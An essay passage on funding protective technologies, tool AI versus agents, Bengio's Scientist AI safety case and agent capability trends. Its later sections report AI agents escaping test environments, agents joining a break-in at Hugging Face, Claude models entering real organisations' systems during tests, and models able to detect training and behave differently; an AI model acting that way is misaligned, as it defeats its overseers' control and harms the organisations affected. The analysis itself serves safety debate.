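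Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, added a political aim: technologies should make defence easier without giving more power to a central authority. He called his version "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023), where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), he again advises developers to build AI, for now, as tools rather than highly autonomous agents. Moving money from OpenAI to Isomorphic Labs would fit that advice but do little for decentralisation.

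### Four premises

The case for funding protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones depends on four premises: the order in which technologies arrive affects risk, developers can advance protective technologies without advancing dangerous ones equally, people can tell in advance which technologies will be protective, and funding can change the order.

Sandberg supports the claim about the order of inventions with an imagined history. He sees no strong reason why people had to invent vaccines after they began long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, the peoples of the Americas might have escaped the epidemics that followed contact with Europe.

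But some dangers may have no defence that could be developed sooner. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, worries about "recipes for ruin", technologies that could destroy civilisation, that almost anyone could make, and that no institution could govern. The only safe course might be never to discover them. If such recipes exist, accelerating defences cannot protect against them, so the policy has to rely entirely on slowing dangerous technologies.

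Attempts to slow a technology sometimes succeed. Sandberg reviews efforts to restrict technologies ranging from margarine to nuclear weapons, and finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible equipment, when few people want it, or when one body makes and enforces the decision. None of the bans he reviews was completely effective. Frontier AI meets the first condition, because training it takes huge data centres, but many people want it and no single body makes and enforces decisions about it. Nielsen nonetheless thinks that Bostrom dismissed imperfect bans too quickly. He compares them to a lock, which will not stop a determined burglar but still leaves most people better off.

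Protective and dangerous technologies can be hard to separate because the same discovery may lead to both. In *Distorted Innovation*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) notes that the chemistry of Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch led to both synthetic fertiliser and more powerful explosives. Protective research may also depend on the danger existing in some form. McAleese expects research on controlling superintelligence to become more useful as superintelligence approaches, because researchers will then be experimenting on the right kind of system.

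Protective work only has to help defence more than it helps attack, so it need not be completely separate from dangerous work. In some fields it clearly meets this standard. For example, cryptographers are already designing codes to withstand quantum computers, although no one has yet built one powerful enough to break today's codes, and their work does not bring such a machine closer. General AI and scientific tools are harder to separate because they share methods, chips and staff.

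The premise most open to doubt is that someone can identify protective technologies in advance. Many analysts feared that Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield, though it sounded defensive, would make the United States more willing to strike first. Even a vaccine could help an attacker who immunised his own side before releasing a disease. Nielsen, who gives both examples, still thinks vaccines are protective on balance. He worries more that well-informed people confidently disagree about what counts as protective. For instance, Bostrom listed surveillance as a risk-reducing technology, but Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default.

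Experts have also missed dangers entirely. In the 1960s, Soviet military censors saw no military use for Pyotr Ufimtsev's work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, so they let him publish it. American engineers translated his book and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

Sandberg, who tells that story, replies that prediction is easier when the danger follows from a technology's defining feature, when the technology improves in small steps, or when it spreads slowly. For example, research that makes a virus more transmissible is obviously risky. He thinks differential development is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies because they have so many indirect effects. This is one reason to fund narrow tools. A funder can judge a model that screens DNA orders far more confidently than an assistant that millions of people use for different purposes, though the funder may still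 conclude that the narrow tool is dangerous.

There is fairly good evidence that money can change the direction of research. Acemoglu reviews a study in which the economist Amy Finkelstein examined three American policy changes between 1986 and 1993 that made certain vaccines more profitable. She estimated that clinical trials of those vaccines became 2.5 times as likely. She found no increase in patents, possibly because the necessary science already existed. The study is therefore evidence that money can bring a known protection to market sooner, but not that it can speed up discovery. Longer support can also lower prices, as it did for solar modules, whose price has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total volume shipped.

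Differential technological development may be too slow to help with AI. Critics of Buterin's first essay objected that human-level AI could be three years away and superintelligence another three, so accelerating good technologies would not be enough. Buterin found this the most compelling criticism, and he accepts that under such short timelines society would also have to slow dangerous technologies. He would begin with legal liability and, if that proved too weak, would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two.

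*AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), from the research group Forethought, argues that during rapid progress even a small speed-up could let a protective capability arrive before the danger it guards against. Commercial developers will build the most obviously profitable applications anyway, so extra funding might advance those by only weeks or months, but it could advance neglected ones by many months or even years.

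A single funder can start a protective project, whereas slowing a technology usually requires many parties to agree. Acceleration is therefore easier to arrange than delay, although a badly chosen project can raise total risk.

### A race between two arrivals

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose that a dangerous technology arrives at rate *a* and its protection at rate *b*. A rate of 0.2 a year means an average wait of five years. If the rates are constant and the arrivals are independent, the chance that the danger comes first is

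∫₀^∞ *a*e^(−*at*) × e^(−*bt*) d*t* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The first part of the integral is the likelihood that the danger arrives at time *t*, and e^(−*bt*) is the chance that protection has not arrived by then. If the danger comes first, people wait another 1/*b* years for protection on average. The expected unprotected time, counted as zero when protection comes first, is therefore *a*/(*a* + *b*) × 1/*b*.

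| Change | *a* | *b* | Chance that danger comes first | Expected unprotected time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 50% | 2.5 years |
| Protection arrives at twice the rate | 0.2 | 0.4 | 33% | 0.8 years |
| Danger arrives at half the rate | 0.1 | 0.2 | 33% | 1.7 years |
| Protection doubles, but the spending also speeds up the danger | 0.25 | 0.4 | 38% | 1.0 years |

Doubling *b* and halving *a* have the same effect on the order of arrival, but doubling *b* leaves people unprotected for half as long as halving *a* does. The length of that gap matters for a danger that people could use repeatedly, such as a method for making pathogens. For a superintelligence that might escape control as soon as it exists, a later defence may be useless, so the chance in the fourth column matters more than the length of the gap. Halving *a* also postpones the danger from an average of five years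 to ten.

In the last row, the extra spending advances the danger by 25% but still does a lot of good. In general, spending lowers the chance that the danger comes first if it raises *b* by a larger percentage than *a*. A funder of scientific tools therefore does not need to show that the tools have no dangerous uses or spillovers.

The example also helps explain the disagreement between Bostrom and Nielsen over superintelligence. If superintelligence doubled both rates, danger would still come first half the time, but the expected unprotected time would fall from 2.5 years to 1.25. If it quadrupled *a* but only doubled *b*, danger would come first 67% of the time.

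Developers often start on a protection only after they have seen the danger, so the two arrival times are not independent, and the odds are worse than the formula gives. Protection is also seldom complete. But a protection that arrives after the danger can still help. The working-paper version of *Differential technology development* (2022) concludes that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology.

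### Why markets may choose a bad direction

Economists have given several reasons to doubt that investors already put the right amount into protection. If they did, no one would need to redirect them. Acemoglu's *Distorted Innovation* contains the model that comes closest to addressing how to divide research between two technologies.

In that model, the two technologies are imperfect substitutes, as clean and dirty energy are. A fixed number of scientists choose which one to improve, and they go where the profits are higher. Each technology has a markup, *μ*, which is the percentage by which its sellers price it above cost. Each also has an external harm, *τ*, measured relative to what the technology adds to output. Scientists ignore this harm because they do not pay for it. Let *n* be the level of technology 2 divided by the level of technology 1. The best ratio for society, compared with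 the one the market produces, is

*n*(society)/*n*(market) = [(*μ*₁/*μ*₂) × (1 + *μ*₂)/(1 + *μ*₁) × (1 − *τ*₂)/(1 − *τ*₁)]^(*σ*/(1 − *δσ*))

Here *σ* measures how easily the economy substitutes between the two sides, and *δ* measures path dependence, or how much past progress in a technology makes further progress easier. The market does too much research on technologies with high markups or large external harms.

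In an invented example, the markups are equal, technology 1 is harmless, technology 2 has a *τ* of 0.2, and *σ* is 1.5. Without path dependence, society would want the ratio to be 72% of the market's. If *δ* is 0.4, it would want 43%. The harm is the same in both cases, but path dependence makes the market's mistake larger. If *δ* is greater than 1/*σ*, research eventually concentrates on a single technology, and which one survives depends largely on which had the early lead.

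Acemoglu estimated the model with data on automation, health care and energy, and found suggestive evidence of large distortions in all three. He did not use it to compare general AI with scientific tools, and no one has a reliable figure for *τ* in either case. He suspects that AI researchers put too much effort into matching human performance because they find that goal exciting, but he leaves such fashions out of his calculations because they are hard to measure.

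The assumption that the number of scientists is fixed is important because it means every researcher who takes up one technology leaves the other, so displacement is complete. Money for protein measurements or clinical trials would displace far less.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model how fast to adopt a single new technology. The technology makes productivity grow faster, but it may also cause a disaster, after which some of the sectors that adopted it cannot switch back. No one knows at first whether a disaster will happen, and people become more optimistic as time passes without one, so the best policy is to adopt slowly at first and then faster. When the possible damage is proportional to the productivity gains, a technology that promises faster growth calls for slower adoption, because there is more to lose. Companies that do not bear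 the full damage adopt inefficiently, and a rule that treats every sector alike generally does not correct this. The model supports holding AI back in the riskiest uses, but it includes no alternative technology to fund, so it does not show that funding scientific tools would help.

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Charles Jones asks when the benefits of AI justify a risk of extinction. In his simplest model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of extinction. Society can stop using AI at any time and keep the income it has gained. It should stop when a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk. Jones starts the value of a year of life at 6 years of consumption, and it rises as people become richer.

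The answer depends heavily on how much people value extra income once they are rich. With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the value of a year of life rises by 0.1 a year, and society uses AI for 40 years and accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster (a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 instead of 1), society stops using AI after four and a half years and accepts about a 4% chance of extinction. Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI lengthens their lives as well as raising their incomes.

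His model treats AI as a single technology that brings both longer lives and a risk of extinction. Advocates of scientific tools dispute that the two must come together. If narrow models could deliver much of the medical progress without the risk of losing control, better health would be a weaker reason to press ahead with general AI.

### Are scientific tools the protective technology?

Some scientific tools protect people, especially against disease. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev et al., 2023) describes EVEscape, which was trained on viral sequences collected before the Covid-19 pandemic. It forecast which mutations would help the virus evade antibodies. Vaccine designers can use such forecasts to prepare for future variants, although the same knowledge could help someone make a virus more dangerous.

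Narrow models could also improve the screening of DNA orders. Sandberg notes that screening has to do more than compare each order with a list of known pathogens. A model that predicts what a protein does might flag a dangerous gene even if its sequence is unfamiliar.

But better design may not bring protection much sooner. Moderna settled on the sequence for its Covid-19 vaccine within days of scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing. For a virus of that kind, a perfect design model would barely change *b*. It could matter more for diseases such as HIV, where researchers still do not know what an effective vaccine should look like.

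Much biological protection needs little AI of any kind. In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines a city stopping a pandemic in 2042. Most residents rely on filtered air, and portable testers warn them when the virus is present. A funder worried about engineered diseases should compare the best protein model with both a better chatbot and better ventilation.

Most of the nine protective applications on Forethought's list suit general AI. They include forecasting, fact-checking, negotiation, treaty verification and automated research on AI safety. Only monitoring for pandemic pathogens belongs mainly to a natural science. The others involve reading, reasoning, writing code or dealing with people, which are the strengths of large language models. The table sorts several of these applications, together with vaccine design, by the kind of AI they would probably need.

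| Protective use | AI it would probably need | Main risk it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine design | Protein and virus models | Biological misuse |
| Pathogen monitoring and DNA screening | Genome and protein models, with ordinary software | Biological misuse |
| Forecasting and fact-checking | General assistants | Competitive haste, by improving decisions |
| Negotiation and treaty verification | Mostly general models, with sensors | Competitive haste |
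| Information security | General coding agents | Misuse and loss of control |
| Automated research on AI safety | General agents | Loss of control |

Scientific tools help most against biological misuse and do little directly against loss of control. A genome model, for example, cannot test whether an agent is deceiving its operators. If loss of control is the main worry, an extra dollar may protect most when spent on applying existing general models to safety research, and Forethought recommends collecting data and building tests to support this. But this protection depends on the technology it is meant to make safe. An agent good enough to automate safety research could probably automate much other AI research too, so *a* and *b* would rise together. Forethought also warns that coordination tools could help a small group seize and keep power.

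Scientific tools could still reduce the risk of loss of control indirectly, by substituting for more general systems. If a drug company can get what it needs from a model that returns molecules and stops, it has less reason to buy an autonomous AI scientist. Solar panels substitute for coal in the same way, and the risk falls only to the extent that people buy less of the riskier product. A protein model cannot draft contracts or write software, so it competes with general AI for only a small part of the market. Substitution is plausible within drug discovery and materials research, but it is unlikely to slow the development of general agents by much.

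Investors also have little reason to choose the most protective scientific tools. Nielsen observes that the makers of Covid-19 vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and he argues that safety is a public good that markets undersupply. Some of Isomorphic's models may help against a future pandemic, but its investors are paying for medicines. A general shift of private money into AI for science would therefore produce much drug discovery and relatively little pathogen detection, unless a government or charity paid for detection specifically.

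## Are tools safer than agents?

A drug company that buys a molecule-design model instead of an autonomous AI scientist lowers the risk of losing control only if the model is the safer of the two. Researchers have argued since 2012 about whether tools are safer than agents. A system that takes no actions cannot do much by itself, but some of the researchers most worried about advanced AI think much of the safety of tools is an illusion. In this debate, "tool AI" means AI meant to inform human decisions and leave the acting to people. The term usually refers to systems with very broad abilities, so it covers far more than narrow models like AlphaFold.

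### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed tool AI in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that wanted to work out how to build a superintelligence with good goals. His main example, reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The user can follow the route, ignore it or change the settings, and the program has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

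According to Karnofsky, tools and agents differ in one step. Both use their data to calculate which action would most increase some quantity. An agent then carries out that action, whereas a tool shows people the action, its likely consequences and the alternatives. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can write software that displays the result instead of acting on it. He thought that almost all software worked this way, and that people should therefore expect even an AI with general human-level abilities to do so by default.

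He answered several objections. A tool would not gather data by dangerous means, he argued, because it would treat its existing data as fixed and could print a suggestion for collecting more. It could help to improve its own design in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds. Some people told him that programmers would build agents anyway to beat their rivals. He replied that programmers in such a hurry would not stop to use the Singularity Institute's theories either, so the remedy was security measures against launching unsafe agents. That is a fair answer to the institute, but it does not solve the problem of programmers racing to build agents.

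Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, responded a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012), which focused on how a tool calculates an answer before displaying it. Google Maps cannot check every route, so it needs shortcuts, and its answer depends on those shortcuts as well as on what the user wants. Harder problems need more inventive shortcuts. Computer scientists took about 30 years to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, and they had to invent new methods and run them on a cluster of computers. An AI that outperformed people on such problems would have to do original research and write its own code before it displayed an answer.

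The display step has problems too. An AI might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and biologists might have no way to confirm that the protein would fold as predicted. Programmers could respond by rewarding the system for explanations that people understand, but then they would be rewarding it for its effects on people's minds. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system tells him that he will certainly die soon, and he kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

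Yudkowsky also denied that most software waits for approval. Cars apply stability control without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice the programs that make suggestions because those are the ones they deal with directly.

Both men were partly right. The language models of the early 2020s could write, translate and program without pursuing any lasting goal, which is closer to Karnofsky's picture than to his critics'. Developers soon turned these models into commercial agents by adding memory, software tools and training on long tasks.

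### Pressures that turn tools into agents

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom compared tools with oracles, which answer questions; genies, which carry out one command and wait for the next; and sovereigns, which pursue broad goals indefinitely. He thought that ordinary software is safe mostly because it is not very capable, and that the danger begins when a program searches through so many possible solutions that its programmers cannot foresee what it will find.

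One of Bostrom's examples was a simple evolutionary search. Researchers used it to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without a component that such circuits normally need. The search met their criterion in a way they hadn't intended, with a circuit that used the tracks on its board as an aerial and amplified signals from nearby computers. A much more powerful search for a plan to end a disease might also meet its criterion by means that nobody would accept, and people might not notice before they carried out the plan. Bostrom also worried that a powerful search might begin to plan its own work, for instance by seeking more computing power. He argued that if agent-like behaviour is likely to emerge anyway, it may be safer to design an agent deliberately.

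*Tools want to become agents* (Armstrong, 2014) gives a shorter argument for the same conclusion. If someone asks a tool AI for the best plan within the available resources, those resources include the AI itself. It may be better at the job than any person, so the best plan may be to put the AI in charge. A person would still have to agree, but it would be hard to keep refusing advice that was often correct.

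The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks competition will push developers the same way. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, he argues that agents will be more valuable than tools because they do not have to wait for a person to approve each step. He also argues that they will be more intelligent, because thinking well involves many choices, such as which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and which experiment would be most informative. A system that learns to make these choices by trial and error should eventually outperform one that passively takes what it is given, even at answering questions.

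Current training methods give mixed support to Branwen's claim about intelligence. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) that models see most of their data about the world in pre-training, when they learn to imitate text. This suggests that passive prediction supplies most of their knowledge. But developers then teach models to reason privately before answering, using reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes the successful ones more likely. This makes models better at problems with checkable answers, so learning to choose their own steps does seem to add to their ability, as Branwen expected.

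In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler described a future in which general intelligence need not take the form of an agent, a model he called comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a document or designing a chip, with limited time and resources, and then stops. Together the services would be general, but none of them would need a lasting goal. Some services build and test new ones, so AI development could become very fast without any single system rewriting itself. To plan a bridge, for example, a city could use one service to draft designs, another to simulate them and a third to look for faults, and officials would choose among the results.

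Drexler's model comes closer than any other proposal in this debate to a world of many specialised tools. So far, however, the industry has favoured general systems. One large language model now does translation, programming and customer service, because training on many tasks produced better results than building a separate system for each. Customers may also want one system to coordinate all the services, and coordination over many steps is the kind of work agents do. Drexler did not claim that agents would be absent or harmless. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later passage in which he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents was "assumed, not debated".

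### Scientist AI

The most developed current plan for a powerful tool is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). It would explain and predict, and people or other software would decide what to do. Despite its name, it would not plan or run its own research.

The design has two main parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data and estimates how probable each one is. An inference machine then uses the theories to answer questions. It does not pick a favourite theory but averages over all of them, giving the more probable ones more weight. If *D* is the data, *T* a theory, *x* the circumstances and *y* a possible answer, the probability it should report is

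*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*T* | *D*) × *P*(*y* | *x*, *T*)

where the sum runs over all the theories.

A hypothetical example shows why the averaging matters for safety. Suppose someone asks whether releasing a modified bacterium would ruin a lake. One theory has a 90% probability of being correct and implies a 0.1% chance of ruin, while the other has a 10% probability and implies a 30% chance. The weighted average is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. A system that relied only on the more likely theory would report 0.1% and miss nearly all the danger.

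The same estimate can act as a guardrail. An agent proposes an action, Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause a specified harm, and software blocks the action if the probability is above a limit people have set. With a limit of 1%, the guardrail would stop the release of the bacterium. Bengio and colleagues also want scientists to use the system directly, because its probabilities can show which experiment would best distinguish between competing theories. The yeast robot Adam chose experiments in a similar way, but it also ran them.

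LawZero, the non-profit organisation that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, thinks agency requires three things: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. To keep Scientist AI from becoming an agent, LawZero wants to limit the first two and pursue the third. One precaution is against self-fulfilling forecasts, such as an election forecast that might come true by discouraging some voters. Operators can ask the system to predict what would happen in an imagined world where it does not exist, so that its answer has no effect on the events it describes.

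The 2025 paper also predicts that Scientist AI would become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single best solution and the extra computing would bring the system closer to it. Agents trained to earn rewards may instead get better at finding loopholes. If the prediction is correct, a developer could use more computing power to make Scientist AI more capable without the usual loss of safety. No one has yet tested this on a full-scale system.

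### The safety case and its gaps

A system trained only to predict might still acquire goals by accident. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that this is unlikely, based on two features of the training.

Contextualisation separates facts from statements about them. Software would convert a sentence such as "this drug is harmless" into a record that a particular person wrote it on a particular date. The predictor would then have to estimate separately whether the drug is harmless. This lets it learn from text by explaining why people wrote it, whereas a model that learns to imitate the text may pick up the writers' aims, including a wish to survive.

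The other is consequence invariance, which means that developers never reward or select a predictor for what happens after it answers. They train each version on a fixed dataset. If they later learn that an answer had good or bad effects, they can add that fact to the data for a future version, but they cannot use it to score the current one. The predictor can learn to forecast the effects of its answers without any pressure to bring about particular effects.

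The central theorem puts a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, its probability of causing a given serious harm would be above a chosen threshold:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of possible predictors with similar scores on the training objective. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. With invented values, if *R* is one in a billion and *C* is a thousand, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

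The paper argues that *R* is tiny because the harms it considers require many coordinated errors. A predictor would have to call a series of dangerous steps safe, across many separate questions, while staying accurate elsewhere. Random errors would almost never form this pattern. *C* should be small because training never rewards it.

The theorem does not give a value for either quantity, so how strong the case is in practice depends on whether *C* is small. A sceptic who expects powerful search to produce hidden planning will expect *C* to be large. The paper acknowledges that a goal-seeking process could form inside the network and give coherent explanations while steering a few critical answers. It argues that such a process would have to reveal itself in the explanations or make serious errors, which is plausible but needs testing. The paper also specifies what contextualisation must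 achieve but does not give a finished method.

The safety argument for Scientist AI covers only the predictor's own hidden goals. It leaves out deliberate misuse, honest mistakes, attacks through malicious questions, and agents built around the predictor. Scientist AI could therefore greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI and still help someone design a weapon.

### What LawZero has built so far

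LawZero began in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026). By December 2026 it had a theory, some experimental work and substantial new funding, but no working Scientist AI to show the public. It plans to demonstrate its first products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that would monitor systems such as Claude and Gemini.

Its experiments include a study of existing language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked the model which sentence it was. The models could easily tell, often with perfect accuracy. One of the disturbances resembles a technique that developers use only in training, so a model might work out when it is in training and behave differently then. The finding strengthens the case for training methods that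 do not depend on watching a model behave well, but it is not evidence that Scientist AI works.

In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip company Nvidia had donated computing to train and evaluate core parts of Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million in funding from Canada and Germany. Soltys (2026) reports in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* that the organisation will use the money to open a Berlin office and set up a computing partnership in Canada. The full amount is about a thousandth of what OpenAI and Anthropic raised in the first half of the year, so if Scientist AI falls behind commercial agents, it will be hard to tell whether the cause was its design or its budget.

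### Other ways to define a safe tool

Aguirre's criterion, the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, is broader than Karnofsky's. Intelligence lets a system outthink people, generality lets it do so in almost any field, and autonomy lets it act without their approval. People keep some advantage over a system that lacks one of these. Aguirre would reserve the heaviest liability and licensing rules for systems that are strong in all three.

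His scheme explains why a narrow tool and a passive general model might both be acceptable, but generality is harder to add than autonomy. Making AlphaFold general would mean building a different model, while a general model may need only some extra software and further training to become autonomous. A passive general model is therefore closer to the dangerous combination than a narrow model with similar ability in its field.

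To use the scheme, regulators would need to measure autonomy separately from intelligence. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests measuring how rigidly a system keeps its preferences across tasks, how far it proceeds without human oversight, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. A chatbot with web access could score low on all three, while a simple program that kept retrying a task for days could score high on persistence.

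The physicist Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute with Aguirre and others, defines a tool differently, as AI that people can control. He would require companies to give a quantitative guarantee that a system is controllable before releasing it, much as aircraft and drug makers have to show that their products are safe. The obvious objection is that this makes tools controllable by definition. An autonomous agent would count as a tool as long as it obeyed, so the advice to build tools would amount to advice to build AI safely.

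Tegmark's definition still works as a legal standard because it puts the burden of proof on the developer. An aviation regulator can likewise require a low failure rate without telling engineers how to design the wing. But the definition gives an investor a reason to prefer a protein model to an agent only if the protein model's makers could more easily supply the guarantee it requires. They probably could, since it is easier to establish what a system will do when it can only return coordinates.

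The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think control of AI depends more on institutions than on design. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that people can keep AI as a tool without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect organisations to adopt it slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They also say companies have been cautious because agents cannot reliably do everything they can do in principle.

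Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption fits hospitals better than software. Hospitals face regulation and severe consequences for errors, while a programmer can often discard bad code and try again. Developers have given agents wide access to computers, and in 2026 some agents escaped their test environments. Companies may respond by tightening control, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. But they deployed agents quickly, which is evidence against relying on slow adoption to keep AI a tool.

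### Testing the argument for tools

The case for tools can be set out as four premises:

1. Tools have no goals of their own.
2. A system without goals does not resist control.
3. Tools can provide the benefits that people want from AI.
4. Tools will stay tools.

Whether a system has goals depends partly on how one describes it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) notes that one could even describe a rock as having the goal of rolling downhill. A common test is whether the description is useful. Describing a chess program as having a goal helps predict how it will respond when an opponent blocks its plan. The same description adds nothing for AlphaFold, which does not look for another way to succeed if its coordinates are wrong. Chat assistants are a harder case. A language model trained only to predict text is not goal-directed, according to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*,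 but developers typically make it so when they train it to follow instructions and win approval. The claim that tools lack goals is therefore sound for most narrow scientific models but doubtful for assistants like ChatGPT, even when they cannot use tools.

The link between goals and resistance to shutdown is the best-supported part of the argument. Bengio explains that staying in operation, learning about the world and gaining control over it are useful steps towards almost any goal. A system with no goal has no such reason to avoid being switched off. A model that imitates people might still reproduce talk of self-preservation from its training text, but this is much less of a concern with a model trained on proteins.

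A system that does not resist being switched off can still do harm. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health software company Epic, that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Hospitals could switch it off at any time, but they first had to discover that it was failing. People could also follow a plan they do not understand, as in Bostrom's worry about powerful search. A system's lack of goals protects much better against a struggle for control than against bad advice.

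Whether tools are enough depends on the benefits sought. In medicine, they may provide a large share of the benefits, since much of the delay comes from trials that no agent can skip. In office work, much of the value comes from having the task done for you, so a tool that only gives advice saves less labour. Some protective work, such as stopping a cyberattack in progress, also requires a faster response than a person can give. Tools could therefore satisfy many scientists but would disappoint most investors funding agents.

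The claim that tools will stay tools is the weakest of the four. Karnofsky's description of a tool shows that it can be turned into an agent by replacing the step that displays its output with one that executes it. Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could do this to Scientist AI by asking it what to do to achieve a goal, carrying out the answer, reporting what happened and asking again. A short program could run that loop without a person. LawZero itself is researching agentic extensions of its predictor, though with a guardrail around them (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026).

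*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that training AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whether or not its makers want that, and that AI companies are trying to build agents anyway because customers want them. A rule or a contract could keep some tools passive, but they will not stay passive on their own.

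*LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that better planning tools could make agents more dangerous. If tools become excellent planners before anyone builds strong agents, it argues, the first strong agents will be able to use all of that planning ability at once. It considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on planning tools, so that influential agents arrive while planners are still weak. This worry was more persuasive before agents became common, because developers now quickly turn new general models into agents, leaving less time for unused ability to build up. A protein model is not a planner, although it could make an agent more capable in biology.

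A tool's narrowness matters most when someone turns the tool into an agent. Running AlphaFold in a loop would produce a stream of protein structures, while running a general predictor in a loop could produce an agent able to write software, persuade people and plan. Bengio and colleagues therefore list narrow knowledge among the ways to make agents less dangerous, along with fewer permitted actions and shorter planning horizons.

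Still, the argument supports low autonomy more directly than it supports narrowness. Scientist AI would take no actions, though its designers would make it as general as they could. Adam was narrow, yet it ran its own experiments. A funder worried mainly about loss of control could reasonably support either a general predictor or a genome model, and should be more cautious about a narrow agent with a laboratory. By that standard, funding Isomorphic's predictive models would support safer AI, but funding its agents might not.

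## What general-purpose agents have done

In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. Concluding that funding general agents increases risk would require showing both that the money makes agents more capable and that the added capability leads to harm. The first is much easier to show than the second.

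### From money to capability

A frontier lab spends much of its investors' money on computing power to train and run models, and running them has itself become expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the AI used by the company's median researcher at $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

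METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures what such spending produces by the length of the tasks that agents can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. It then fits a curve for each agent that relates its chance of success, *P*, to the time *t* that a person needs. The curve can be written as

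*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵝ)

where *β* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half, so *h*, the agent's time horizon, is the length of task that it completes half the time. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *β* is 1, an invented value. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. A long horizon is therefore compatible with frequent failure on much shorter work.

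Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours by November 2026, compared with about an hour in March 2025. They estimate that horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold a year. Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. For example, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that they were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

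Tenfold growth in time horizons need not mean tenfold growth in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. The trend in horizons still looks solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), by a pseudonymous analyst, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. However, a systematic error could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

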